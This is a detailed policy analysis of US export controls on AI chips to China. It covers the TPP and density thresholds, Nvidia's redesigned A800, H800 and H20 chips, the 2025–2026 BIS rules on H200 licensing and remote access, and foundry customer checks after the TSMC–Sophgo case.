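# Designing export controls on AI chips that last

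## How chip export controls work and why they keep being rewritten

Export controls are laws that require a seller to get government permission before sending certain goods, software or know-how abroad. The United States has long applied them to items with both civilian and military uses. On 7 October 2022 it extended them to the processors that companies use to train and run advanced AI, and to some of the machinery for making those processors, with China as the main target. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an office of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the rules and has revised them at least once every year since.

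Some of that revision is routine, because chips improve and a fixed limit becomes outdated. When BIS issued its first big update in October 2023, *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*, from the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, relayed press reports that more updates would follow at least annually. But most of the rewrites also responded to a workaround, and workarounds are easier to understand once it is clear how many parties handle a chip.

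### One chip, from design to cloud customer

Nvidia's engineers use specialised software to lay out the circuit of the H200, an AI processor from the generation before the company's Blackwell chips. *Where the Chips Fall*, a guide to the 2022–2024 controls from the Washington think tank CSIS, names Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens EDA as the market leaders in this software. A government can intervene even at this early stage by requiring a licence to export it. BIS imposed such a requirement in the spring of 2025, then dropped it in July after China agreed to resume licensing rare earth magnets for US firms, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025).

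The design goes to a foundry, in this case in Taiwan, which manufactures chips to other firms' designs. The foundry's machines come from a few suppliers, mostly Dutch, Japanese and American, so governments can control the machines as well as the chips. A foundry knows which production process it is running but may not know what the finished chip will do. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) notes that contracts can bar a foundry from analysing the customer's design file, and that performance is hard to judge from the file anyway.

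The foundry or a separate packaging and test company (OSAT) then packages the processor with high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Without this stacked memory, a modern AI chip runs far below its potential. If an OSAT does the packaging, the silicon leaves the foundry before anyone can measure the finished product, and BIS singles out that handover as a diversion risk. HBM offers another point of control because three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, supplied the whole market in 2023, according to CSIS.

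A server builder then mounts the processors in computers, which distributors or resellers may sell on, perhaps more than once. US rules cover computers that contain controlled chips as well as the bare chips, and they apply to re-exports from one foreign country to another and to transfers within a country. The government can therefore, in principle, intervene at every resale, but it will usually learn of one only if somebody reports it.

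At the end of the chain, a data-centre operator installs the servers and rents them out. The customer may be in another country and never handle a chip, so customs officers have nothing to stop. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) points out that the operator already meters usage for billing and could cut a customer off. BIS has applied controls at this step too since November 2026. Its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires licences for chips bound for data centres that supply significant computing power to companies from China and other embargoed countries.

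The early steps in the chip supply chain involve few companies, nearly all in the United States or friendly countries, so a regulator can talk to every one. Those companies know little about who will use the chips. Resellers and data centres know more, but they are numerous, and many operate where US officials have no power to inspect. Much of what goes wrong with the controls comes from this mismatch.

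### The legal machinery

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 is the legal basis for chip export controls. BIS applies it through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), and *Part 732* sets out the steps for exporters to follow. For an H200, the steps are roughly as follows.

Export controls apply only to items that US law reaches. The EAR cover American goods and can still apply after those goods leave the country. They also cover foreign-made goods with more than a minimal share of US content, as the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) explains. For chips, the foreign direct product rule matters more. It puts goods made abroad under US control when US technology was used to make them. BIS considers it "extremely challenging" to make chips above its performance limits without American technology, software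 and tools, so the rule covers a processor made in Taiwan. In December 2024, BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) extended the same approach to more chipmaking equipment.

An exporter checks whether an item is on the Commerce Control List, where each entry has a code. Advanced AI chips and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) fall under 3A090, and computers containing such chips fall under 4A090. Whether a processor is covered depends on performance thresholds.

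Whether a chip export needs a licence depends partly on where the chip is going and who will receive it. Country Group D:5 contains the countries under a US arms embargo, including China, and the chip rules usually name Macau alongside this group. Since November 2023, the location of the buyer's headquarters has mattered as well as the buyer's address. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirms that an exporter needs a licence to supply a company in any foreign country if the company's ultimate parent is headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau. Separately, the Entity List names particular organisations to which exports need a licence.

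If an export needs a licence, the exporter must apply to BIS unless a licence exception applies. BIS's *Part 772* defines a licence exception as permission to export, under stated conditions, something that would otherwise need a licence. BIS judges applications according to its licence review policy. Under a "presumption of denial", it nearly always refuses, and some lawyers regard the policy as a ban in practice. Under case-by-case review, there is no presumed outcome. A change of review policy can therefore matter as much as a change to the control list. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved H200-class chips bound for China from presumed denial to case-by-case review, with conditions, but kept the licence requirement.

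These rules depend on what the seller knows. The EAR's definition of knowledge, quoted by GW Thompson Law, includes "reason to know" and "an awareness of a high probability" as well as certainty, so a seller cannot escape liability by choosing not to check. BIS also publishes "red flags", warning signs such as a customer's claim about a chip that does not match its design. A seller who encounters one must investigate and, if doubts remain, should ask BIS for advice or apply for a licence.

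The 2018 Act also exempts BIS from the usual requirement to publish a draft rule and take comments before the rule takes effect. Many of the chip rules are "interim final rules", which take effect almost at once and are open to comment afterwards. This allows BIS to move quickly, but companies may not see a rule's text until they already have to obey it.

### What the controls are for

BIS's stated aim is military. It argues that large AI models can improve the design of weapons, including weapons of mass destruction, and speed up military planning and logistics, and that China needs advanced chips to build them. It also cites surveillance and repression, and the November 2026 rule adds cyber-espionage and disinformation. That rule uses "Super Intelligence" or "SI" throughout because Executive Order 14434 replaced the term "artificial intelligence" in US government documents. An "advanced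 SI semiconductor" is what earlier rules called an AI chip.

Officials have also described a broader aim than denying China weapons. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, then national security adviser, called for "as large a lead as possible" in technologies such as AI. Tang and Tran argue that Washington has never settled whether it wants to cap China's capability, slow its progress or merely shape the conditions under which it develops. The choice changes what counts as failure. If the aim is a cap, every large leak defeats it. If the aim is delay, leaks may be tolerable when the chips arrive late and at a high price. If the aim is to keep Chinese firms dependent on American products, the policy is meant to allow some sales.

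Critics of the controls argue that selling chips keeps US firms competitive and China reliant on them, while refusing to sell pushes China to build its own. Defenders answer that sales fill exactly the gaps China cannot yet fill itself. The Congressional Research Service reports both positions and notes that China adopted its plan for a world-leading chip industry in 2014, eight years before the first chip rule. That weakens the critics' case somewhat, because the controls may have sped up the plan but did not start it.

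### Rule, response and repair

The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes the controls as expanding "in fits and starts". One of the larger changes began on 13 May 2025, when BIS said it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme from the last days of the Biden administration, and would replace it (Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*).

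| Date | Rule or announcement | Response or remaining gap | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | BIS requires licences for advanced chips and some chipmaking tools bound for China | Nvidia designs the A800 and H800 to fall below the limits | October 2023 rule |
| October 2023 | BIS redraws the limits, adds countries and covers Chinese-headquartered firms abroad | Nvidia designs the H20; shell companies buy chips; memory stays uncontrolled | Rules of December 2024 and January 2025; H20 licence requirement in 2025 |
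| December 2024 | BIS controls HBM and more chipmaking tools | Chip designers can still misstate performance to foundries | January 2025 foundry rule |
| January 2025 | BIS tightens foundry and packaging checks and issues the AI Diffusion Rule | Industry and allied governments protest against the Diffusion Rule | Non-enforcement from May 2025 |
| May 2025 | BIS announces that it will not enforce the Diffusion Rule | Doubt arises over sales to Chinese firms' foreign subsidiaries | May 2026 guidance |
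| January 2026 | BIS opens case-by-case review for H200-class chips to China | Tang and Tran warn that the conditions are hard to audit inside China | A House bill would require Congress to approve such licences |
| May 2026 | BIS confirms that sales to those subsidiaries need licences | Chinese firms can still rent chips in other companies' data centres | November 2026 rule |
| November 2026 | BIS restricts large-scale remote access, adds five countries and rescinds the Diffusion Rule | Morrison Foerster advise operators to consider separating affected customers' computing | Comments close on 19 January 2027 |

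CSIS sorts the failures of the first three rounds into three kinds, and they call for different remedies.

A technical gap arises when the regulator measures the wrong thing. The 2022 rule relied heavily on how fast chips exchange data with one another. CSIS argues that regulators underestimated what a buyer could do with many weaker chips, and that chipmakers could meet the limit on paper by selling chips with adjustable speeds. BIS dropped the measure in 2023, but the new limits still left out memory, which matters because a fast processor sits idle if data reaches it too slowly. BIS added high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to the controls a year later. More enforcement would not have closed either gap, because using them was legal.

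Companies can legally get around an export control when its limits are clear and fixed. Nvidia's A800 and H800 chips, which were redesigned around a cut-off, are the standard example. Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, said of such chips, "I'm going to control it the very next day," but BIS had taken a year to restrict those two. Changing who owns a business can also take it outside the controls. Huawei, which was on the Entity List, sold its Honor business to a Chinese government consortium in November 2020. The Congressional Research Service reports that BIS did not list Honor, which went back to licensing technology from US and foreign firms. Clear limits still have an advantage, because honest companies can tell whether they are complying.

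Illicit evasion means breaking the rule, for example by smuggling, falsifying paperwork or using a front company to hide the real buyer. CSIS cites investigative reports of single orders worth more than $100 million, for complete servers as well as chips. In these cases the rule may be well worded, but there is no one to detect the violation.

Whether a deal is a workaround or a violation can be disputed. For example, Morrison Foerster calls some of BIS's statements in the November 2026 rule about earlier remote-access deals "contestable".

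CSIS's account stops at 2024, and it fits the later rows of the table less well. BIS itself, rather than engineers or smugglers, created the doubt that followed May 2025 by announcing that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule while leaving it on the books. That rule had absorbed the older licence requirement for Chinese-headquartered firms abroad, so exporters could reasonably wonder whether the older requirement still applied. More than a year later, BIS said that it did. Quartz (2026), citing Reuters, reported that it was unclear whether Chinese AI companies had meanwhile obtained Blackwell chips through subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia. The repeal was still unfinished in mid-2026, when Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls* (2026) noted that the Diffusion Rule remained in the Code of Federal Regulations.

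### Tests of a durable regime

There is no agreed official measure of whether the controls work. In April 2026, a House committee advanced a bill that would require the State Department's intelligence bureau to report on their effectiveness (AIP, *Semiconductor Controls Effectiveness Act of 2026*, 2026). The history above suggests six things to measure.

Coverage is the share of routes to advanced computing that a rule reaches. It has to be judged across all the routes together, because demand shifts between them. Tang and Tran expect that tighter limits on renting chips could push some customers back towards buying or smuggling them, and that making chips easier to buy would reduce demand for rentals.

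The chance of detection is the probability that someone with power to act learns of a breach while action is still useful. It combines with the cost of evasion, which includes the premium a barred buyer pays, the delay, the weaker hardware and the expected penalty. Suppose a smuggler earns a margin *m* on each shipment that gets through and loses *L* on each one caught, and the probability of being caught is *p*. Smuggling is profitable when (1 − *p*)*m* is greater than *pL*. If *L* is five times *m*, the authorities must catch more than one shipment in six to make smuggling unprofitable. Scarcity raises *m*, so a control that keeps chips scarce also raises the reward for evading it.

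Speed of revision means how long regulators take to close a workaround after it appears. So far they have typically taken a year, which is long when a new generation of chips may arrive in that time.

Export controls also burden lawful trade through lost sales, delays, legal fees and customers who switch to other suppliers. Official estimates are a poor guide to this burden. BIS estimated that the January 2026 rule would add 28.3 hours of licensing paperwork a year across the whole industry, which can hardly have included the customer screening, supply data and laboratory tests that the rule also requires.

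The last test is legal and political stability, or whether a rule can survive courts, allies, Congress and a change of president. Fast revision undermines this stability because companies and allied governments plan around rules they expect to last. A rule's survival also depends on more than whether it is legal. The 2018 Act forbids fees in connection with export licences, and the Constitution forbids taxes on exports, yet under the H200 arrangement chips incur a 25% tariff when they enter the United States for testing on the way to China. The Congressional Research Service finds the arrangement's legality debatable, but adds that the chip companies have little reason to sue because they could lose their licences if they won. A legally doubtful arrangement may therefore last for years, while the AI Diffusion Rule stayed in the regulations for 22 months without BIS ever enforcing it.

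## Deciding which chips are controlled

Entry 3A090 sets limits for AI chips instead of listing them by name. To find out whether a chip reaches those limits, exporters have to calculate how much arithmetic it can do, both in total and per square millimetre of silicon.

### Measuring a chip

AI models spend most of their computing time multiplying pairs of numbers and adding up the results. BIS therefore measures a chip by its total processing performance (TPP):

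TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the peak number of multiply-and-add steps the chip can do per second, in trillions, and bit length is the size of the numbers it multiplies. The formula has a 2 because the industry conventionally counts each multiply-and-add as two operations. Datasheet figures usually include this doubling already, so an exporter multiplies the advertised trillions of operations per second by the bit length. Most AI chips can work at several bit lengths, and the highest resulting TPP is the one that counts.

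Nvidia's H100, for example, does 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, which gives a TPP of 15,832. Nvidia also advertises twice that speed, but the higher figure relies on skipping zeros in the data, which BIS does not count. The H20, which Nvidia designed for the Chinese market, does 296 trillion 8-bit operations a second, for a TPP of 2,368. BIS also measures quantities of chips in TPP. rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, a policy proposal by Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, equates a quota of 26,900,000 TPP with 1,700 H100s. The November 2026 rule on remote access sets its limit for whole data centres at 12,000,000 TPP, or about 760 H100s.

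A designer could easily get around a limit on TPP alone by splitting one large processor into several small ones and selling them as a set. BIS therefore also considers performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip in square millimetres. A small chip with a TPP of 2,000 and an area of 200 square millimetres has a density of 10, which is high enough for the chip to be controlled. Only silicon made with modern, non-planar transistors counts towards the area, so a designer cannot lower the density by padding the package with cheap older silicon.

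The entry as BIS published it in February 2025 has two bands for data-centre chips:

| TPP | Upper band (3A090.a) | Lower band (3A090.b) |
|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | Any density | – |
| 2,400 to under 4,800 | Density of 5.92 or more | Density of 1.6 to under 5.92 |
| 1,600 to under 2,400 | Density of 5.92 or more | Density of 3.2 to under 5.92 |
| Under 1,600 | Not controlled | Not controlled |

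A chip with a TPP of 2,400 would need more than 1,500 square millimetres of silicon to stay out of both bands, but standard lithography machines cannot print a single chip larger than about 860. The practical ceiling for staying out of them is therefore 2,400 for a data-centre processor made in one piece. The H20 is just below that ceiling. It uses the same 814-square-millimetre piece of silicon as the H100, with most of the processing power disabled, so its density is about 2.9, also just under the relevant limit of 3.2.

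Chips that are "not designed or marketed for use in datacenters" fall outside both bands if their TPP is below 4,800, whatever their performance density. BIS included this exemption so that the controls would not catch large numbers of gaming and workstation cards. But the exemption depends on the seller's intended use for the chip, and a buyer may use it in a datacenter anyway.

### Chips built to fit the limits

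Nvidia has redesigned its products for China after each major change in the limits. Its published specifications show what it cut and what it kept:

| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB per second) | Chip-to-chip speed (GB per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | about 2,000 | 600 |
| A800 (for China) | 4,992 | about 2,000 | 400 |
| H100 | 15,832 | 3,350 | 900 |
| H800 (for China) | 15,832 | 3,350 | 400 |
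| H20 (for China) | 2,368 | 4,000 | 900 |
| H200 | 15,832 | 4,800 | 900 |

Under the October 2022 rule, a chip needed a licence only if it reached 4,800 on processing power and exchanged data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. The A100 was slightly above the first limit and exactly at the second. Nvidia could have avoided the licence requirement by reducing either processing power or connection speed. It reduced connection speed, so the A800 and H800 kept all the processing power that matters for AI.

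BIS measured connection speed because developers train a large model on thousands of chips at once, and the chips have to keep exchanging results. But engineers can arrange the work so that the chips communicate less, or communicate while they are calculating. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, reported that it trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s. The H800's slower connections required some engineering effort but did not stop DeepSeek from training a competitive model.

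The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (October 2023) dropped the connection-speed test and replaced the old criteria in 3A090 with the two simpler bands. The A800 and H800 were now controlled on the basis of their processing power alone. Nvidia responded with the H20, which has only 15% of the H100's processing power but about 20% more memory bandwidth, the speed at which the processor can read from its memory.

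Memory bandwidth matters because a language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory for each one. A model with 70 billion parameters stored at 8 bits each takes up 70 gigabytes. An H20 can read all of that about 57 times a second, so it can write up to about 57 tokens a second for a single user. An H100 can write only up to about 48, although it can do nearly seven times as much arithmetic per second.

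The H20 loses this advantage as more people use the chip at once. A chip can read the parameters once and apply them to many users' requests together, so with enough requests, arithmetic becomes the bottleneck. In this example, ignoring other demands on memory, the H20 reaches that point at about 37 simultaneous requests and the H100 at about 295. Training and reading long prompts also depend mostly on arithmetic, so the H20 is a poor training chip. It is much better suited to inference, which means running a finished model.

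The December 2024 controls on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) did not cover the H20, because they apply to memory sold on its own and exclude memory already packaged with a chip whose main function is processing. BIS restricted the H20 separately. Nvidia told investors in April 2025 that it now needed a licence to sell China the H20, or any other chip that matched its memory bandwidth, its connection speed or a combination of the two.

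Chinese companies have since turned to workstation cards. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than three million of Nvidia's RTX PRO 5500 cards at about $11,400 each, according to a Reuters report based on unnamed sources and carried by BNN Bloomberg (*ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders*, 2026). *Nvidia blames “outdated” curbs as China orders $35bn of RTX PRO 5500s* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies want the cards mainly for inference. A year earlier, they had shown little interest in the RTX 6000D, a similar card that Nvidia had cut down to meet the rules, because they hoped Washington would soon allow something better.

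Orders on this scale show that a per-chip threshold does not cap total processing power. Three million cards with a TPP just under 4,800 would have as much processing power on paper as about 900,000 H100s. The cards would be harder to link together for training, but that matters much less for inference. Limited production may cap the total in this case. One of Reuters's sources said Nvidia had told partners to expect only 5% to 10% of what they had asked for.

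### The January 2026 rule

By moving to case-by-case review in January 2026, BIS made it possible to sell China chips far above the limits in 3A090.

To qualify, a chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. BIS gives the H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples. The MI325X has a TPP of about 20,900 and a memory bandwidth of 6,000 gigabytes a second, according to AMD's published figures, so BIS appears to have set the limits around products already on sale. Nvidia's B200, from the newer Blackwell generation, has a TPP of about 36,000, well above the limit. The bandwidth limit covers every kind of working memory connected to the chip, so a designer cannot avoid it by using something other than HBM.

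The applicant's exports to China also must not delay any US customer's order or use foundry capacity that would otherwise make similar or better chips for the United States. Total exports of a product to China and Macau may not exceed 50% of what US customers have received. BIS's introduction to the rule describes this cap in terms of shipments, but the legal text measures it in TPP, counted from the product's US launch to the date of the application.

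Read literally, the cap allows no exports of a chip made only for China, because it limits exports to half of US sales and such a chip would have none. This has the useful side effect of giving Nvidia no reason to design another H20 for this route. The cap is a much weaker limit on China's computing power, because it rises with American purchases. If US customers have bought two million of a chip, one million can go to China, regardless of how China might use them.

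Before export, an independent laboratory must confirm the chips' specifications. The laboratory must be headquartered in the United States, test the chips there and have no financial stake in the deal. It may test a sample from each batch if it chooses the sample itself. Testing is a good way to catch a more powerful chip with the wrong label, but it cannot show what happens to a correctly labelled chip after it reaches China.

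For that, BIS relies on promises from the buyer, which the exporter collects and passes on:

- The chips must not serve military, military-intelligence or weapons purposes, and the buyer must screen its own customers so that barred parties cannot use the chips over a network.
- The exporter must give BIS a list of intended remote users in, or with parent companies in, China, Macau, Russia, Belarus, Iran, North Korea, Cuba or Venezuela.
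- A buyer that rents out the chips must not pass on the weights of a model trained on them (the numbers that make up the finished model) to anyone the licence application did not disclose, unless BIS agrees.
- The application must describe physical security at the site.

The condition on model weights is broad. Alibaba rents out computing power and publishes the weights of many of its models for anyone to download. On a literal reading, publishing a model trained on licensed H200s would breach the condition. But BIS would have trouble proving a breach, because published weights don't show which chips were used to train them.

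The easier review policy applies only to exports from the United States to users in China and Macau. BIS still presumes that it will refuse shipments from other countries, which is why chips made in Taiwan have to pass through the United States first. It also presumes that it will refuse exports to Chinese companies' data centres outside China and Macau. A Chinese firm has a better chance of getting a licence for an H200 in Shanghai than for one in Malaysia, even though US officials might find it easier to check on the chip in Malaysia.

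The decision to allow these sales drew heavy criticism in Congress, including from the president's own party. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on China, objected in a letter to the commerce secretary that it could give China "potentially millions of chips that are generations beyond its domestic capabilities" (Moolenaar, 2025). Matt Pottinger, a former deputy national security adviser, told a House hearing that the sales would "supercharge" China's military modernisation, according to The Star's *Trump administration faces backlash over Nvidia H200 AI chip sales to China* (2026). BIS argues that the rule supports American leadership in AI and that its supply conditions give US customers priority. Much of this dispute depends on how many chips are sold, since a few thousand H200s would make little difference to either side's argument but a million would matter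 a lot.

### What BIS approved and what Nvidia sold

BIS approved the sale of more than 879,000 of the 3.4 million Nvidia and AMD AI chips that companies asked to sell to China, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). The approved buyers include Alibaba and Tencent, which the Department of War designates as Chinese military companies. That designation doesn't settle whether they are military end users under the January rule, which uses the narrower definition in the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reported, citing three unnamed people, that BIS's head, Jeffrey Kessler, had pressed staff to approve H200 sales faster.

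Far fewer chips reached Chinese data centres. In July 2026 Kessler told Congress that shipments so far were "trivial" (Quaggin 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). By then the main obstacle was Beijing, which wanted Chinese companies to rely less on American technology and made them seek its own permission to import. The first deliveries under those permits came in August (James 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*), and most of each company's US-licensed allowance had to stay outside the mainland.

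In early November about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong, while several large Chinese internet companies had received about 10,000 each, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), another Reuters report based on unnamed sources. Later that month Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter to 25 October and was no longer shipping them. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that she gave no reason for stopping.

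These two figures are hard to reconcile. Sales of $2.4 billion for 600,000 chips would be $4,000 per chip, about a third of the price of an RTX PRO 5500. Either Nvidia had not yet recorded most of the stockpile as sales to China, or the sources overestimated its size. The number of H200s in use in China is therefore uncertain, though all the evidence puts it well below the number BIS approved.

This makes 2026 a poor test of the January rule. Beijing's import policy held back sales more than BIS's conditions did, and Beijing could relax it at any time. The policy also weakens the argument that selling chips keeps China dependent on American technology, since a government that wants to avoid dependence can refuse to buy. Chinese companies clearly wanted the chips. One of Reuters's sources said that by the end of October, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan for a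 server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year before.

### Keeping a limit current

The TPP limit of 4,800 dates from 2022, when it roughly matched the A100. It was still in the February 2025 text, when the best American chips had several times that. A fixed limit covers more products as chips improve, including some that nobody would use to train a large model. Regulators then have to add exemptions or raise the limit.

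A fixed threshold lets a designer calculate years ahead whether a product will need a licence, but it also makes redesigns like the A800 and H20 easy to plan. BIS can make such redesigns harder by measuring more chip properties, as it did with memory bandwidth in January 2026, but designers will then look for properties it still does not measure.

Some members of Congress would use a named chip as the limit. The proposed AI Overwatch Act would give Congress oversight of sales to adversaries of any processor equal to or higher in capabilities than the H20, according to Bloomberg Government's *Congress Revisits Export Curbs After Trump’s H200 Approval* (2025). A separate proposal would ban sales of Blackwell chips. Naming a chip makes the limit easy to explain, but "higher in capabilities" is ambiguous for a chip that beats the H20 on one measure and falls short on another. The H20 itself,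 for example, has more memory bandwidth than the H100 but far less processing power.

Scheduled revision would keep the numerical limits but update them on a set schedule, such as every January. Allied governments could prepare their own rules for the same date, and officials would not have to wait for a scandal to act. BIS has already written future changes into one rule, under which some of the transistor-count limits that foundries use to screen chips rise in 2027 and again in 2029.

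Chips take years to design, so under a schedule a company could start work on a product that complies with the rules and find that it is illegal to sell by the time it is ready. Nvidia faced a similar problem with the H20, when it warned investors that the April 2025 licence requirement could cost it up to $5.5 billion in unsold stock and purchase commitments. Buyers would also stock up before each revision. BIS could help designers by publishing the numbers several years ahead, but it would have to guess how fast chips will improve, and everyone would have longer to plan around the limits.

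Another option is to tie the limit to the best American chip. Suppose China could buy any chip with less than half the TPP of the best one on sale in the United States. If the best chip is the B200, the limit is about 18,000 and the H200 qualifies. If Nvidia then releases a chip twice as fast, the limit rises to about 36,000 and the B200 is on the borderline, even though no official decided to allow its export. Nvidia would help set its own export limit each time it launched a faster chip.

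This automatic loosening suits a policy of keeping a lead over China, since the limit stays a fixed distance behind the American frontier. It would undermine a policy of capping China's capability, because the level of capability that is dangerous does not rise when Nvidia releases a new chip. BIS could require officials to approve each increase, but that would turn the formula back into a scheduled revision.

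One reason to tie the limit to the best Chinese chip is that there is little point in refusing to sell China what it can already make. Such a limit would also let US companies compete with Chinese chipmakers for the same customers. Moolenaar's objection to the H200 implies this kind of test, because he compares the chip with China's domestic capabilities.

The main weakness of a parity rule is that Chinese companies can match a chip's performance much more easily than its supply. A company might be able to make a few thousand excellent processors but not a million, and those few thousand would be enough to allow unlimited imports of comparable American chips. The rule would therefore have to count production volume as well as performance, and volume is harder to observe from outside. BIS would also need reliable information on Chinese chips, and Chinese firms would have a reason to exaggerate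 their results if doing so let them import better chips.

Burga's proposal would make the limit depend on the chip's security features instead. As described on rebuilding.tech, BIS would lower the number of chips that a company in certain less trusted countries could receive each year without a licence, from the equivalent of 1,700 H100s to about 200. The limit would stay at 1,700 for chips with a "High Security" certificate. To earn one, a manufacturer would have to show that a chip can help confirm which country it is in, or that it is much less useful for barred purposes such as training dangerous models. Either feature would have to be costly to tamper with.

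This gives chipmakers a commercial reason to develop such features before a scandal forces them to. BIS would state the goal and let companies work out how to meet it, so it would not have to write precise specifications for technology that does not exist yet. Burga cites a precedent from 2016, when BIS exempted sensitive data from ordinary export rules if the sender encrypted it to a high standard. Cloud companies adopted the standard and now advertise it.

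The comparison with encryption is weaker than it first appears, because a smuggler has the whole chip and as much time as they like to work on it, whereas someone who intercepts encrypted data does not have the key. Burga accepts that a determined government could defeat the features, and so would not use them to justify sales to China or Russia. The proposal is therefore mainly a way to reduce smuggling through other countries, and it leaves open which chips China itself may buy.

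Burga also argues that the plan carries little risk even if the features fail, because uncertified chips would face tighter limits than before and certified chips would face only the old ones. That holds as long as BIS lowers the quota for uncertified chips. If companies lobbied successfully to keep the old quota for uncertified chips and add a larger one for certified chips, a broken security feature would leave the controls looser than before. The legal details would also need reworking, because the plan relies on a licence exception from the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS has rescinded.

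## Customer checks by foundries and packaging companies

A performance limit only works if someone measures the chip, but the foundry that makes the chip often has only the customer's claims about its performance.

### The Sophgo dies

In October 2024 TechInsights, a Canadian company that takes electronics apart to see who made the components, opened a Huawei Ascend 910B, an AI processor that competes with Nvidia's chips in China. It found a die (the bare piece of silicon inside the package) from Taiwan's TSMC, the world's largest foundry. US rules had barred TSMC from making such chips for Huawei since 2020.

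Sophgo, a Chinese design firm with links to the bitcoin-mining machine maker Bitmain, ordered a die from TSMC that matched the one in Huawei's processor. TSMC told the Commerce Department about the match and stopped supplying Sophgo. Sophgo denied doing any business with Huawei, but BIS added it to the Entity List in January 2025.

Nobody outside the companies knows exactly how many dies TSMC made. CSIS estimated in March 2025 that it made more than two million, and Lennart Heim, then a researcher at RAND, estimated nearly three million. Huawei's next processor, the 910C, uses two dies, so even the lower figure would be enough for about a million processors if none were lost in packaging.

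Reuters reported in April 2025 that the Commerce Department's investigation could cost TSMC $1 billion or more, because the law allows fines of up to twice the value of the transactions. The department had not announced a penalty by the end of 2025.

It is hard to say how much TSMC should have noticed. Sophgo was not on the Entity List when it placed its orders, and a foundry cannot tell from a die whose product it will go into. But TSMC did know the die's size and manufacturing process, and BIS based its new rule on those two facts.

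### The January 2025 rule

BIS had already advised foundries, from October 2023, to treat an order as a red flag if the product would contain high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and more than 50 billion transistors. In the foundry rule of January 2025, BIS (2025) conceded that chips with fewer transistors could also exceed the limits in 3A090, so the advice did not cover those orders. A customer could also order a die just under the threshold and hire a packaging company to build it into a more powerful product. BIS wrote that the risk of designers misrepresenting their chips "is not hypothetical".

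The new rule relies less on what the customer says and more on the production process and the transistor count, which the manufacturer can check.

The rule covers logic chips (processors and similar chips, but not memory) that a foundry makes on a "16/14 nanometer node" or anything more advanced. A node is a generation of manufacturing technology, and smaller numbers mean newer generations. The rule also covers any logic chip with non-planar transistors. This is a very wide range of chips, since foundries have been making 16-nanometre chips, which go into phones, televisions and cars, for about a decade.

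When a foundry or packaging company wants to export such a chip, it must presume that the chip belongs in 3A090.a, the upper band of the AI chip controls, and that it is meant for data centres. The data-centre presumption stops a customer from escaping the controls by calling the product a gaming chip. Only foundries and packaging companies must presume this, so a shop that sells phones need not prove anything about the processors inside them.

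A company can overcome the presumption in three ways.

The foundry can rely on the designer's own statement about the chip if BIS has approved the designer or the designer counts as "authorised". WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Export Control Compliance Requirements for Semiconductor Fabricators* (2025) describes this statement as an attestation that the chip falls below the performance threshold. No transistor limit applies in this case.

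If the foundry packages the chip itself, outside Macau and the Country Group D:5 countries, it can attest that the finished product's transistor count is below the limit.

If another company does the packaging, it can make the same attestation about the count, as long as BIS has approved the company.

The company calculates a package's transistor count by multiplying the area of each die by the number of transistors the process can fit into a square millimetre, then adding up the dies. If a 5-nanometre process fits 150 million transistors into a square millimetre, a 200-square-millimetre die counts as 30 billion transistors, however many the customer's design actually contains. The foundry therefore doesn't need the design file, which its contract may forbid it to analyse.

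The limits depend on whether the package contains HBM:

| Date of export | With HBM | Without HBM |
|---|---|---|
| To the end of 2026 | Under 30 billion | Under 30 billion |
| 2027 | Under 30 billion | Under 35 billion |
| 2029 onwards | Under 30 billion | Under 40 billion |

The preamble to the rule gives no figure for 2028, and BIS presumably intends the 35 billion limit to continue. The rising limits allow for ordinary processors, whose transistor counts keep growing. Apple's M4, a chip for laptops and tablets, already has 28 billion transistors. Chips with HBM get no such allowance because few products other than AI and scientific processors need memory that fast.

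BIS considers it "very unlikely" that a chip below the limit is an advanced AI chip. That is probably true of ordinary orders, but much less likely to be true of a chip designed to pass the test. A 190-square-millimetre chip with the same performance per square millimetre as Nvidia's H100 would have a TPP of about 3,700, and at the density assumed above it would count as having 28.5 billion transistors. It would pass the transistor test but still fall in the upper band of 3A090. A real chip that small would lose some speed to fixed overheads, but it would have to lose more than half to escape the controls.

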